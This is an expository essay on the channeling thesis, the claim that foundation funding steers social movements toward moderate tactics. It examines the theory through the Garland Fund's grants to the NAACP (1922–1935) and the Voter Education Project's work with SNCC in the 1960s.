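# Foundation funding and the channeling of social movements toward moderate tactics

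## What foundations fund and what the channeling thesis claims

The channeling thesis, from the sociology of social movements, holds that money from wealthy outsiders steers a movement toward professional organizations and toward lawsuits, lobbying, research and voter registration, and away from strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. The thesis does not claim that this funding necessarily ends the movement. American scholars developed it mainly by studying the civil rights movement of the 1960s, and people have since debated whether it applies to environmental groups, labor organizing, conservative lawyers and, most recently, AI safety.

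Patronage is money from outside a movement's own members and beneficiaries. Churches, unions, governments and rich individuals can all be patrons, but most of the argument about channeling concerns foundations, organizations that give grants from private wealth under a board that answers to neither voters nor members. A grant is a gift of money for an agreed purpose, which the recipient does not pay back. A project grant pays for one piece of work, such as a report on school spending, while general operating support can be spent on anything within the recipient's mission.

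Social movements have never been the main thing foundations fund. The sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, coded the grants listed in the periodical *Foundation News* and found that the yearly total rose from $315 million in 1962 to $677 million in 1969. What they called social participation grants rose from $3.7 million to $54.9 million, or from 1.1 to 8.1 percent of the total. These grants went to recipients such as community groups working for open-housing laws, and sometimes directly to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the Sierra Club or the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The list left out grants under $10,000 and any that foundations did not report, and the category included more than movement groups, so the figures are more reliable for the trend than for the amount.

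US tax law also shapes what foundations fund. Donors can deduct gifts to groups that qualify under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. In exchange, these groups may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. Groups with 501(c)(4) status may lobby freely, but their donors get no deduction. Foundations give mostly to 501(c)(3) groups, so many causes have two organizations, one for research and litigation and one for lobbying. Congress tightened the rules on foundations in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. The rules do not consistently favor moderate tactics, since they limit lobbying, a conventional tactic, but not lawful marches. Sit-ins are harder to fund because they often involve trespass, and foundations may not finance illegal acts.

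### Organizations, tactics and goals

McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, define a movement as a set of opinions in a population that favors changing society, and a social movement organization (SMO) as a formal group that pursues the movement's goals. A movement may have no SMO, and a large one usually has several that compete for the same supporters. An indigenous SMO draws its leaders and most of its support from the people whose grievance it represents. A professional SMO has paid staff, depends on outside money and has few or no active members.

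Disruptive tactics cause losses by interrupting routine. A lunch counter loses business during a sit-in, and a factory loses output during a strike. Institutional tactics use accepted channels, such as courts, legislatures, voter registration and published research. This distinction does not exactly match the law, since a consumer boycott can be legal and still disruptive.

Tactics are also distinct from goals. A lawsuit to end racial segregation across half a country uses a moderate tactic for a far-reaching goal, while workers who shut down a plant over a few cents an hour use a disruptive tactic for a modest goal. The Workers' Alliance of America, a formal organization of the unemployed in the 1930s, called for abolishing the profit system but could not keep relief payments coming. When writers on foundations call a group moderate, they usually mean its tactics. Goals can also shift, which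 a count of demonstrations would miss. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis uses the term "movement capture" to describe funders using their leverage to redirect an organization's agenda.

### Outside money as a cause of movements

Until the 1970s, most American sociologists explained social movements by grievances. In their account, people suffered, came to share a belief about why, and acted. McCarthy and Zald thought the evidence was weak, since several studies had found little relation between how deprived people were and whether they took part in collective action. They proposed assuming that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and asking who organizes it and with what resources. The approach became known as resource mobilization theory.

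The economist Mancur Olson had pointed out a problem for any movement that seeks a shared benefit. If it wins a new right or a cleaner river, everyone affected benefits, including those who stayed home, so each person has little reason to help. McCarthy and Zald answered that support can come from people who don't stand to benefit. They used the term "conscience constituents" for individuals and organizations that support a social movement organization (SMO) without standing to gain directly from its success. People with the most money to spare tend to have the fewest grievances of their own, and some of them will give money to address other people's. One of the hypotheses in the 1977 article is that the more resources sympathetic outsiders have, the more likely SMOs are to form, regardless of the beneficiaries' own resources.

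They also hypothesize that as a society's spare wealth grows, more of it reaches movements. More money brings more organizations, and competition among them pushes newcomers toward narrower goals and strategies. Organizations with larger incomes hire more full-time professionals to handle accounts, lobbying and fund-raising. Once there are enough organizations, people can make careers by moving among them. In this account, outside money comes near the start of the sequence, whereas older theories treated it as at most a help to a movement that grievances had already produced.

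The 1973 essay offered indirect support. Commentators at the time described a "participatory revolution", yet voter turnout in the 1960s was close to that of the 1950s, and in a 1962 national survey more than half of adults belonged to no voluntary association. Foundation grants and staff jobs had grown much faster than participation. McCarthy and Zald admitted that much of their argument was inferential and speculative, and their case studies are stronger evidence than their trend data. The Citizens' Board of Inquiry into Hunger and Malnutrition got its money from an anti-poverty group, the United Auto Workers and six foundations. Its professional staff won wide press coverage and a television documentary, and hungry Americans had no part in running the board. The National Council of Senior Citizens, which campaigned for what became Medicare, claimed 400,000 elderly members by the end of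 1961. Its main funder was the AFL-CIO, a labor federation, and the council's staff recruited those members only after the campaign was under way.

None of this implies that funders make movements more moderate. McCarthy and Zald did argue that once an SMO's money comes from outside the group it speaks for, that group loses control over the SMO's leaders. They also reported an interview study of 247 large corporations, 201 of which had some social action program. The organizations that gained most from new corporate giving included the NAACP and the Urban League. Only three firms gave to CORE, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee or the National Welfare Rights Organization, which businessmen considered more militant. One San Francisco executive wanted to give neighborhood by neighborhood to avoid the demonstrations that had hurt his competitors. These donors were companies, not foundations,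 but the pattern is a very clear case of donors choosing recipients by their tactics, though it does not show whether the money changed the NAACP.

### Piven and Cloward on disruption

Piven and Cloward (1977), in *Poor People's Movements*, were much more pessimistic about organizations. They studied the movements of unemployed workers and industrial workers in the 1930s, the southern civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. They concluded that the gains in all four cases came from mass defiance. Employers and the government yielded to large strikes, and southern authorities yielded to civil disobedience, because the disruption was damaging.

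Piven and Cloward argued that formal membership organizations blunted the militancy that had given movements their influence, because their leaders tended to entrench themselves and form ties with officials and other elites. Most of the organizations collapsed anyway when the unrest subsided. Piven and Cloward acknowledged that the industrial unions had lasted and had protected their members, but attributed this to the unusual position of workers in mass production, which most poor people do not share. They also noted that southern civil rights leaders had concentrated more on coordinated mass action than on signing up members. To critics who found the gains of these movements meager, they replied that a movement's gains should be judged against what was possible at the time. Southern Black people had gained political rights and with them a large reduction in terror.

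They were criticizing the mass-membership organizations that left-wing organizers choose to build, which differ from staff-run groups that live on grants. Applying the argument to foundations takes one more step. A grant needs a payee, so it goes to an organization rather than a crowd. If organizations do dampen revolt, grants that create more of them will also dampen it, even when the donor would welcome a strike.

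Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, accepted that disruption leads to success and that people can mount it without formal organization, but rejected Piven and Cloward's further claim that formal organization is necessarily incompatible with mobilization. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine *Dissent*, pointed out that many of the cities with the highest relief spending or monthly payments, including Rochester and Buffalo, do not appear in Piven and Cloward's discussion of protest. The criticism is fair, though a city missing from a book may still have had protests. Jenkins's correction matters more for the channeling thesis because it makes the thesis a claim about what tends to happen, not what must happen. Some organizations will take money and continue to disrupt, and the interesting problem is identifying which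 organizations will do so.

### Four positions on what funders do

The strongest claim against funders is co-optation, which holds that patrons use money to tame or end a movement and is partly a claim about motive. The channeling thesis does not assume this motive. A program officer who sincerely wants the movement to win may still prefer a lawsuit to a blockade, and the movement may then win in court.

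Pluralists think that funders simply add resources. In their view, patrons differ, groups apply to those who like their work, and grants let the groups do more of it. A fourth view is that many organizations are patron-founded, meaning that they exist because a funder started them or paid for their start. Some funders go further and practice field-building, funding a connected set of groups, careers, meetings and standards rather than a single organization. McCarthy and Zald's professional SMOs fit this fourth view best.

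The positions lead to different expectations about when grants come, who gets them and what follows.

| Position | Timing of grants | Recipients | What grantees do afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | During or soon after unrest, when elites feel threatened | Groups and leaders able to cause trouble | Give up protest; the movement shrinks |
| Channeling | After protest has begun, in reaction to it | Professional and moderate groups ahead of militant indigenous ones | Add staff, lawsuits and lobbying; the movement continues with less disruption |
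| Pluralist | Whenever a cause gains sympathizers | Groups with varied tactics | More of what they did before |
| Patron creation | At or before a group's founding, sometimes before any protest | New groups and the people a funder recruits to run them | Follow the founding plan, often institutional from the first day |

The timing of grants does not separate the positions well. A rise in grants after a wave of sit-ins fits both co-optation and channeling, but a pluralist can reply that protest publicizes a cause and so attracts donors. Militant groups can also help or hurt support for moderate ones, which is known as the radical flank effect. Riots may make a legal defense fund look like a sensible place to put money even if no donor intends to moderate the movement. The last column of the table separates the positions better, but it is harder to fill in because someone has to record what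 each group did before and after its grant. The sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert later attempted something similar for civil rights.

### Selection, transformation and founding

Suppose tenants in some city have been withholding their rent. Five years later, the rent strikes have stopped, and the movement's one prominent organization is a law center with eight staff, a foundation grant and a long list of suits against landlords. The movement looks moderate, and at least three histories could have produced this result.

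In one case, the center was suing landlords from a borrowed office before the strikes began, and the foundation chose it for that reason. This is selection, in which funders choose groups that are already moderate. In another case, the center's leaders had organized the strikes. The grant paid for lawyers, the lawyers needed cases, and eventually nobody called a strike. This is transformation, in which a group becomes more moderate because a funder pays it. In the third case, called founding, no center existed until the foundation hired a lawyer and told her to open one.

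A visitor in the fifth year could not tell transformation, selection and founding apart without knowing when the center opened, who first funded it, what it did before the grant and how similar groups without grants had fared. The difference matters for judging the funder. If transformation explains the change, the strikes would probably have gone on longer without the grant. If selection explains it, the strikers may have given up for their own reasons, and the grant only made the lawyers more visible. Selection and founding can still moderate a movement as a whole without changing any group's tactics, because the part that sues grows while the part that strikes does not, and new recruits and reporters go to the part that has an office.

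The shift toward moderate tactics may also have had little to do with money. Freeman (1979), in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations*, describes how civil rights groups before 1964 sometimes held sit-ins to force employers to hire Black workers, with CORE supplying many of the people willing to risk arrest. After Title VII of the Civil Rights Act made job discrimination illegal, the movement turned to filing complaints and going to court. The NAACP had plenty of lawyers, but CORE had few, and its role in these fights faded. Freeman adds that the women's movement could not use sit-ins against employers at all, because the existence of a legal channel made such a disruptive tactic look illegitimate. Foundation grants rose over the same years that CORE declined, so a researcher could easily mistake the effect of Title VII for an effect of the grants.

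## The Garland Fund and the NAACP, 1922 to 1935

In 1920 Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, refused an inheritance of about $1 million, telling newspapers that private property was the main cause of the country's unrest. Roger Baldwin, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to take the money and give it away. In 1922 Baldwin incorporated the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, to distribute it. In 1930 the Fund's directors pledged $100,000 to the NAACP for lawsuits against segregation. That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling that states could not segregate public schools. Older histories praised the Fund for starting the campaign. More recently, scholars have argued over whether the Fund's money drew the NAACP away from its fight against lynching.

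The Fund was small and well to the left of other foundations. The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022) reports in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that its assets grew to nearly $2 million during the 1920s stock market boom. By comparison, Andrew Carnegie and his estate had given away some $350 million by the start of that decade. The Fund's dozen or so directors included socialists, labor organizers, a few Communists and James Weldon Johnson, who headed the NAACP and was the only Black director. Their first award paid for strike relief for Pennsylvania coal miners, and almost half of their grants went to left-wing publishing and workers' schools.

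*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) quotes a July 1922 letter in which Garland told the fund's directors not to use promises, conditions or any other means to control a recipient's policy. The board later made it a rule to consider only proposals that groups sent in.

### The anti-lynching grants

In these years the NAACP worked mainly to stop lynching, the killing of Black people by mobs, and the Fund supported that work first. In October 1922 the Fund's directors voted $2,500 for publicity supporting a federal anti-lynching bill, and in January 1923 they added $865.50. The NAACP bought full-page newspaper advertisements to ask readers to write to their senators. The House had passed the bill by a two-thirds majority, but it failed in the Senate.

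In 1923 the NAACP also won *Moore v. Dempsey* in the Supreme Court. After a massacre in 1919, Arkansas had sentenced twelve Black men to death in trials dominated by a white mob, and the Court held that this denied them due process. According to Francis, the victory showed the Fund's directors the value of litigation. The NAACP was already interested in litigating more, and in February 1923 its board was discussing a legal defense fund of $25,000 to $50,000.

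In April 1924, Johnson recommended four ways for the Fund's directors to help Black Americans. The first was to keep supporting the campaign against lynching, and the second was a legal defense fund for more cases like *Moore*. The third was help for Black industrial workers and farmers, and the fourth was a study of how southern states divided school money between the races. The directors had different priorities. In a memo that December, Baldwin put the labor movement first, research and education second, and the protection of minorities third.

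### The directors design a project

In May 1929 Morris Ernst, a lawyer and the Fund's treasurer, complained to his fellow directors that they had no clear purpose and rarely voted for a project with enthusiasm. Baldwin proposed that they put all their money into a few major projects. On May 14 the board agreed to stop taking applications and to consider only projects that its members or committees sponsored. Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett made up the Committee on Negro Work, which handled civil rights.

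That October the committee asked for between $294,000 and $314,000 for an NAACP campaign to win Black southerners equal rights in schools, in voting, on railroads and on juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. Other directors worried about the cost, the reliance on lawsuits and the weak connection to labor.

The committee cut the request to $100,000 and put more emphasis on labor. The Fund's labor grants had gone badly. Union membership fell by a fifth in the early 1920s, and strikes that the Fund supported at textile mills in Passaic and Gastonia failed. Ernst and Johnson argued that more money for unions would be wasted until the country dealt with race, which divided workers and made strikes easier to break. The final plan, in May 1930, dropped voting and proposed suits over schools, segregated railway cars, jury discrimination and residential segregation.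 The committee's 19-page memo mentioned the NAACP's work against racial violence only twice, once as proof that the organization could win in court cheaply.

The directors approved the plan by 6 votes to 5. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, describes the vote as a fight with the board's Communist faction, which wanted to support groups that promoted self-determination for Black people in the South. Baldwin sided with the faction against the NAACP grant.

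A joint committee was to oversee the spending, with Ernst, Baldwin and Gannett representing the Fund and Johnson and Arthur Spingarn representing the NAACP. Francis points out that this gave the Fund three seats to the NAACP's two. But Johnson was also a director of the Fund, and Baldwin had opposed the grant, so the committee did not divide neatly into funder and grantee.

### From four issues to one

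In June 1930, before the NAACP had hired anyone to run the campaign, Johnson wrote a synopsis proposing that it begin with the unequal division of public school funds. The NAACP then hired Nathan Margold, a young lawyer who had studied under Felix Frankfurter at Harvard, to plan the lawsuits. Most of his 1931 report dealt with schools.

Margold advised against suing for equal spending district by district. Each suit would need an expensive trial over local facts, and white officials could return to unequal budgets as soon as the lawyers left. He recommended attacking compulsory segregation itself instead. If Black and white children attended the same schools, he reasoned, a district would find it harder to spend less on the Black children.

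By then the Fund was running out of money. In October 1931 Baldwin told the NAACP that the directors could not meet their pledge, because the Depression had reduced the value of the Fund's securities. In 1933 the Committee on Negro Work asked for only $20,000 for suits over schools and interstate transportation. The directors approved $10,000 and said another $10,000 might follow. Walter White, who had succeeded Johnson as head of the NAACP, protested against dropping the other issues.

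Charles Hamilton Houston, a former dean of Howard University Law School, became the NAACP's full-time counsel in 1934. The Fund had set a budget of $10,000 and two options for the campaign, schools and transportation. Houston concluded that the money could not pay for national campaigns on both, and he chose schools. He brought suits over segregated higher education, teachers' salaries and unequal school facilities.

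### Francis on movement capture

Francis defines movement capture as the process by which private funders use their money to pressure a civil rights organization and influence its decisions. She adapted the idea from economists' work on regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the agencies meant to regulate them. She argues that capture is most likely when an organization is young and has few possible funders, or when its finances are unstable. A funder can then tie a grant to a new goal, or give one item on the existing agenda priority over the others. Francis thinks race was central to the Garland case, but adds that a white funder could capture a mostly white organization too.

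The NAACP met these conditions. Before the Fund's first grant, no foundation had given it money, and no individual had given as much as $1,000. It relied mainly on its members' contributions. The National Urban League, which donors considered less radical, had support from five foundations, including those of Rockefeller and Carnegie. The Fund's pledge was the largest the NAACP had ever received.

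To see whether the NAACP's priorities changed, Francis read the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940, eleven meetings a year. She coded the board's discussions under labor, education, voting and criminal justice, which included lynching and mob violence. The board discussed racial violence more than any of the other issues in every year through 1931. After that, discussion of education rose sharply.

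The minutes are good evidence that the agenda changed and of when it changed, but weaker evidence of why. Once the board had accepted money for school lawsuits, it would have discussed them no matter who first wanted them. Francis also has no similar organization without a Garland grant to compare with the NAACP, so she cannot separate the effect of the money from that of other events in the early 1930s.

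Her other main evidence is a set of letters from March 1930, when the committee was cutting its proposal to $100,000. Ernst scolded White for being slow to send cost estimates. White complained to Johnson that earlier memoranda had already covered the costs. Johnson advised him to meet in person and find out what Ernst wanted, adding that Ernst's plans were probably "the legalistic ones, but you ought to make ours". White then asked Ernst for specific instructions and promised to follow them. When he sent a draft two weeks later, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship".

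White was plainly writing to please a funder. The letters less clearly support Francis's conclusion that Ernst was responsible for the focus on education, since none of the passages she quotes mentions schools. White told Johnson that the NAACP had people ready to start lawsuits, and both examples he gave were challenges to whites-only primary elections. Johnson's word "legalistic" suggests that they disagreed about method as well as subject. Francis presents Johnson as quietly resisting the Fund, but he wrote the June synopsis that put schools first.

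Johnson's two roles make these documents hard to interpret. As an NAACP leader, he had reason to give the Fund what it wanted, but he also helped decide what that was as one of its directors. Francis thinks that being the only Black director limited how openly Johnson could disagree, which is plausible. If so, his public support for a plan is weak evidence of whether he would have chosen it with his own money.

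In a 1918 essay, W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, *The Crisis*, criticized northern foundations that worked for Black southerners without letting them take part in decisions. He preferred block grants, which a Black organization would receive for educational work and spend as it judged best. He distrusted grants that required "cooperation" with a white board. In the mid-1920s the Fund had given him $5,000 to study southern school spending, a grant Francis considers close to his ideal. The 1930 grant, with its joint committee, was the kind he disliked. It also included no money for *The Crisis*. White told Du Bois that he had asked for some, but that it had been dropped by the time the proposal reached the Fund's board.

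### Witt's objections

Witt disputes the idea that the Fund imposed education on the NAACP, partly because the Fund gave the litigation campaign so little. It eventually paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000 it had pledged, and Witt puts the campaign at 3 percent of the Fund's resources over twenty years. But his other figures would leave little more than 1 percent for the lawsuits, since he writes that 5 percent of the Fund's money went to Black organizations and that three quarters of those grants paid for other work.

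But a grant that is small for a funder can be very large for the recipient, and capture depends on its importance to the recipient. The NAACP had also rewritten its plans in 1930, before anyone knew that most of the money would never arrive. The small payment is a stronger argument against capture in later years, because the NAACP and its lawyers continued to bring school cases for two decades after the Fund could no longer pay for them. A group that had taken up schools only for the money could have returned to its earlier priorities. The NAACP may have continued because its leaders had come to believe in the campaign, or because it now had lawyers and cases in that field.

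Witt also shows that the NAACP's leaders were interested in schools well before 1930. Du Bois applied to the Fund in November 1924 to study inequality in southern education, and in December Johnson told the Fund that better schools would help Black workers take their place in industry and the labor movement. This evidence undercuts any claim that the idea came from white directors, but it is weaker against Francis's definition of capture, which includes pushing an existing item up the agenda. Johnson had put schools last among his recommendations in April 1924, and six years later they were first. Francis adds that Du Bois supported many causes and was losing influence in the NAACP, so his interest alone cannot explain the change.

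The larger disagreement is over the purpose of the lawsuits. Witt (2025), *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, presents the campaign as one part of a plan to organize Black workers. Better schooling would prepare them to organize, legal protection would make organizing safer, and equal spending would move state tax revenue into Black communities. On this view, Margold chose to attack segregation because it was the most practical way to get control of school budgets, and integration mattered to him mainly as a means to this.

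*The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (Adams, 2025) quotes a passage from Witt's book *The Radical Fund* (2025) that supports this reading. In it, Johnson and White explain their proposal to the directors. They argued that Black workers did not dare to organize and that money for unions could do little about it, but that the NAACP campaign would create an atmosphere for "bold, aggressive action". But Johnson and White were asking for a grant from people who cared most about labor, some of whom had complained that the NAACP had no labor program. They would have had reason to make the labor argument whether or not it was their main purpose. Evidence that the NAACP was pressing the American Federation of Labor to organize Black workers in 1924 supports Witt's reading more strongly, since no grant depended on it.

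Francis and Witt debated the case directly in an exchange that the legal historian Dan Ernst (2020) announced in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*. Replying to Francis's opening statement, Witt argued that the NAACP's leaders had co-opted the Fund by using its money for an agenda they already had. He has changed his position since that exchange, which came before his lecture and book. He now finds the question of who co-opted whom less interesting and describes the relationship as "mutual remaking", in which Black organizers learned from the industrial unions and labor organizers learned how badly racism in white unions was hurting them. Both sides could easily have learned from each other while one had far more money, so this does not rule out the pressure that Francis describes.

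### Tactics and politics

Francis is probably right that the Fund affected the NAACP's priorities, and Witt is probably right that the Fund did not invent its new priorities. The directors chose the NAACP in 1922 for work it was already doing, and its success with *Moore* made them more confident in it. They tried to shape its agenda after 1929, when they began designing projects themselves and the NAACP had nowhere else to get that much money.

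The case only partly supports the channeling thesis, which is mainly about tactics, because the NAACP did not rely on disruption before the grant. It had held mass demonstrations against lynching, but before 1929 it was also lobbying Congress, buying advertisements and bringing suits, all of which are institutional tactics. The grant favored litigation over lobbying and advertising, and Francis reports that the later work against lynching shrank to a campaign in Congress.

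Ending school segregation was not clearly a more moderate goal than ending lynching, either. Two presidents had condemned lynching by the early 1920s, and the House had passed a bill against it. No comparable group of white politicians supported ending school segregation. Francis makes a strong case that protecting people's lives was more urgent, but that doesn't make it the more radical goal.

The Fund's politics also make it an odd example of wealthy patrons calming a movement. In *How the Radical Fund Sustained Radical Imagination*, Carmen Rojas, herself a foundation president, praises its directors for wanting to replace unjust institutions rather than settle for more diverse leadership within them, as liberal funders would. Some of the strongest opposition to the NAACP grant came from the left wing of the Fund's board, and Garland thought the Fund's gifts to the NAACP were not radical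 enough. The same methods could still have worked for a conservative funder, since they depend on the grantee having few alternatives and the donor having the power to decide what the grant is for.

### Propaganda and the tax code

The Fund also had to deal with the government's decisions about which kinds of political work deserved a tax exemption. When Congress created the modern income tax in 1913, it exempted charitable and educational organizations and, separately, civic leagues that promoted social welfare. During the First World War, it let donors deduct gifts to some exempt groups. Witt (2025), in *When the Tax Code (and Private Foundations) Nudged Americans Toward Nonviolence*, describes how the Treasury then tried to keep these benefits from political advocates. A 1919 rule denied exempt status to associations formed to spread "controversial or partisan propaganda".

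Officials used the rule to disallow deductions for gifts to the League for Industrial Democracy, a socialist group that called for drastic economic change. A federal appeals court denied an exemption to Margaret Sanger's American Birth Control League because it campaigned to change the law. Baldwin had expected this kind of trouble, and in 1922 he and a lawyer had scripted an exchange of letters with Garland using language from the tax regulations. Garland's formal letters from that year may therefore not reflect his private views. The commissioner of internal revenue still denied the Fund an exemption, on the grounds that it financed propaganda.

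The Fund then hired a tax lawyer, Nicholas Kelley, who argued that the propaganda rule applied to charitable and educational groups but not to civic leagues. After a year of lobbying, the government accepted the Fund as a civic league. Donors to civic leagues could not deduct their gifts, but this did not hurt the Fund because Garland had little income to deduct from and Baldwin had stopped looking for other donors. The exemption may have saved the Fund more than $100,000 in taxes between 1922 and 1929, as much as it later pledged to the NAACP. The current tax code keeps the same division and covers civic leagues under section 501(c)(4).

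Witt thinks tax law helped move the American left away from violence. Its rules favored peaceful persuasion. The Fund's largest grantee was Brookwood Labor College, where the pacifist A. J. Muste trained union organizers in nonviolent methods. But Witt cautions that the two changes happening together does not prove that one caused the other, and he gives other reasons for the decline of violence. The government had jailed almost all the leaders of the Industrial Workers of the World, a union that had championed sabotage, and many radicals had decided that violence did not work.

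He also doubts that tax advantages for lawsuits must push movements toward them. A movement that thinks it needs both lawsuits and organizing may use the savings to do more of each. Tax rules are more likely to matter when a movement is already divided over tactics, because they can strengthen one side. Even then, the result may not be moderate in the channeling thesis's sense. Organizers trained at Brookwood helped develop the sit-down strikes of the 1930s, in which Detroit autoworkers stopped production by occupying their factories. The strikers avoided the fighting common on picket lines, but their method was one of the most disruptive American workers ever used.

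## The Voter Education Project and the student activists, 1961 to 1968

In 1960 Black students began sit-ins at whites-only lunch counters across the South. The next year CORE sent Black and white Freedom Riders south on interstate buses to test a Supreme Court ruling against segregated travel, and white mobs attacked them. The Kennedy administration sympathized with the protesters but depended on southern Democrats in Congress. According to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Voter Education Project Launches*, administration officials pressed civil rights leaders to concentrate on registering voters instead, and promised them money from liberal foundations. The money went through the Voter Education Project (VEP), which paid for registration drives in eleven southern states from 1962.

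### What the officials wanted

According to Kilpatrick's *Wiley Austin Branton and the Voting Rights Struggle* (2004), the administration mainly wanted to reduce the confrontations over sit-ins and Freedom Rides by urging activists toward "more 'appropriate' efforts to effect change". Officials also considered the votes the president might gain. John Lewis, then a member of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), recalled that the Kennedys' priorities were "keeping the peace, quelling crises" and positioning the president politically. Kilpatrick relies on earlier historians here, and Lewis was an activist, so neither passage is an official's own statement of purpose. But the two accounts agree, and the people involved seem to have had little doubt about the administration's motives.

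People disagree about whose idea the project was. Louis Martin, an adviser to President Kennedy, said that he and a few colleagues thought of it, persuaded foundations to pay for it, and kept quiet so that nobody would call it a tool of the Democratic Party. *Poll Power, Money Power* (2019), the historian Evan Faulkenbury's introduction to his book *Poll Power*, starts the story in 1958, when Martin Luther King Jr. launched a campaign to register Black voters in a dozen southern cities. King's new organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), could not raise enough money for it. Both accounts can be true, since officials may have picked one of the movement's existing ideas and found money for it.

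From July 1961 to March 1962, about two dozen people met privately in New York and Washington to plan the project. They included King, Roy Wilkins of the NAACP, Justice Department officials and Stephen Currier, whose Taconic Foundation became a main funder along with the Field Foundation and the Stern Family Fund. The Southern Regional Council, an interracial research organization in Atlanta, agreed to run it.

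The council's leaders feared that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would treat voter registration as politics and cancel the council's tax exemption. Process History's *Voter Education Project*, also by Faulkenbury, explains that Taconic's tax lawyer, Adrian DeWind, addressed this by telling the government that the project would study ways of teaching people to register. Grantees would record every dollar they spent, how many people tried to register and any violence they met, and the VEP would publish the findings. Leslie Dunbar, the council's director, later called this "an ingenious kind of theory", since the council would research registration by taking part in it. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, nudged the IRS, which approved the plan in March 1962.

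The civil rights groups were wary too. NAACP officials worried about losing their independence and their senior position in the movement. The planners promised that each group could keep its own goals and decide whether to apply for a grant. Most people at the early meetings also believed that the administration had promised to protect registration workers from violence.

The council hired Wiley Branton to direct the VEP. Branton, a Black lawyer from Arkansas, had sued to desegregate Little Rock's schools. He had also defended Freedom Riders in court, so he was unlikely to oppose direct action.

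### The argument inside SNCC

The decision was hardest for SNCC, which nearly split in 1961 over whether to take up voter registration. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2014) describes its members as mostly southern Black college students and recent graduates who led local sit-ins, Freedom Rides and registration drives. Ben Chin's *Dealing with Funders*, a guide for organizers that draws on Faulkenbury's book, describes the two camps. One, mostly from Nashville, thought the money was co-optation and would distract SNCC from the direct action that had brought it this far. The other, mostly from Atlanta, thought the gains from protest would not last unless Black southerners also had political power.

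Ella Baker, an older organizer who had spent years building NAACP chapters, settled the argument by proposing that SNCC have two wings, one for direct action and one for registration. She expected the difference to disappear once the students reached the most dangerous parts of the South, where white officials would react to Black people at a courthouse much as they did to Black people at a lunch counter.

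Local people asked for registration work before the administration did. In the summer of 1960, Amzie Moore, Medgar Evers and other Black leaders in Mississippi told Bob Moses, who became SNCC's main organizer there, that they needed help with registration more than they needed demonstrations. According to the Civil Rights Movement Archive, fewer than 7 percent of Black Mississippians were registered in 1961. Moses started work in McComb that July. By the fall, SNCC was calling registration the top priority in its memos, months before the VEP had money to give out. The prospect of grants may have helped the registration side win the argument, but it doesn't explain why Moses went to McComb.

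James Forman, SNCC's executive secretary, knew what the funders hoped for. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes him describing taking the money as walking "a thin line of contradiction in the American system". He thought it was justified because SNCC used the money to expose the denial of the vote in rural areas, where the repression was worst.

### Registration in Mississippi

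SNCC received its first VEP grant for Mississippi, $5,750, in May 1962. Its workers had already been in the state for more than a year, living on the hospitality of local families. The grant helped pay for gasoline, flyers and small salaries. After three months SNCC reported 41 new voters.

Branton later sent the Mississippi money through the Council of Federated Organizations (COFO), a coalition of the civil rights groups in the state. In the VEP's first year, white resistance also cost it $472.56 in bail, fines and repairs after attacks. From then on, its budget had a line for "harassment".

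By February 1963 Branton doubted that Mississippi was worth more money, and he sent his field director, Randolph Blackwell, to investigate. On February 28, gunmen in a passing car fired on Blackwell and two other civil rights workers near Greenwood and seriously wounded the driver, James Travis. Branton responded by announcing a "saturation campaign" in Greenwood. In a telegram to Robert Kennedy, he warned that the campaign would meet violence and asked for federal protection.

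Greenwood's police set dogs on people marching to the courthouse to register, and arrested Moses, Forman and several others. The Justice Department asked a federal court to protect the registration campaign, then dropped the request in return for the release of eight jailed workers. City officials made no promise to stop the violence. Branton, whom the department had apparently not consulted, publicly blamed it for failing to win any meaningful court orders in Mississippi.

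Voter registration is a highly institutional tactic, yet in Greenwood it led to marches, jailings and a confrontation between the federal government and the city. Baker had predicted this better than the officials had. Whether registration disrupted a town depended largely on how its white residents responded, which a funder in New York could not control.

In late 1963 Branton stopped funding COFO. He told its officers that the government had neither won useful court orders nor protected civil rights workers, so Black Mississippians would still be afraid to register and registration would not grow much. A history of Freedom Summer from the Civil Rights Movement Archive says the VEP stopped because the projects were not cost-effective. Both reasons fit the figures. Between April 1962 and the end of 1963, the VEP spent $51,345 in Mississippi and counted 3,228 new voters, about $16 each. In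 Georgia it spent $52,958 and counted 46,347, a little over $1 each.

### Grants and voters

The first VEP ran until the fall of 1964 and spent $855,836.59 on 129 projects, an average of about $6,600 each. Five national groups were eligible for its grants: the NAACP, the National Urban League, CORE, SCLC and SNCC. Their shares of the total are hard to determine because the Mississippi money went to their coalition and many other grants went to independent local groups. The identifiable grants to SNCC were small. The VEP raised SNCC's first Mississippi grant to $6,375, which also covered work in Orangeburg, South Carolina, and gave the group about $9,000 between 1962 and 1964 for Albany, Georgia.

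The groups competed with one another, so Branton assigned them separate territories. The NAACP and the Urban League worked where they already had active branches, mainly in less hostile states such as Tennessee, Virginia, North Carolina and Florida. CORE, SCLC and SNCC ended up in Mississippi, northern Louisiana, rural South Carolina and southwest Georgia. Kilpatrick says this was not a deliberate slight, since state officials had driven the NAACP out of many of the harder places. Still, the assignments meant the more militant groups would register fewer voters per dollar, however well they worked.

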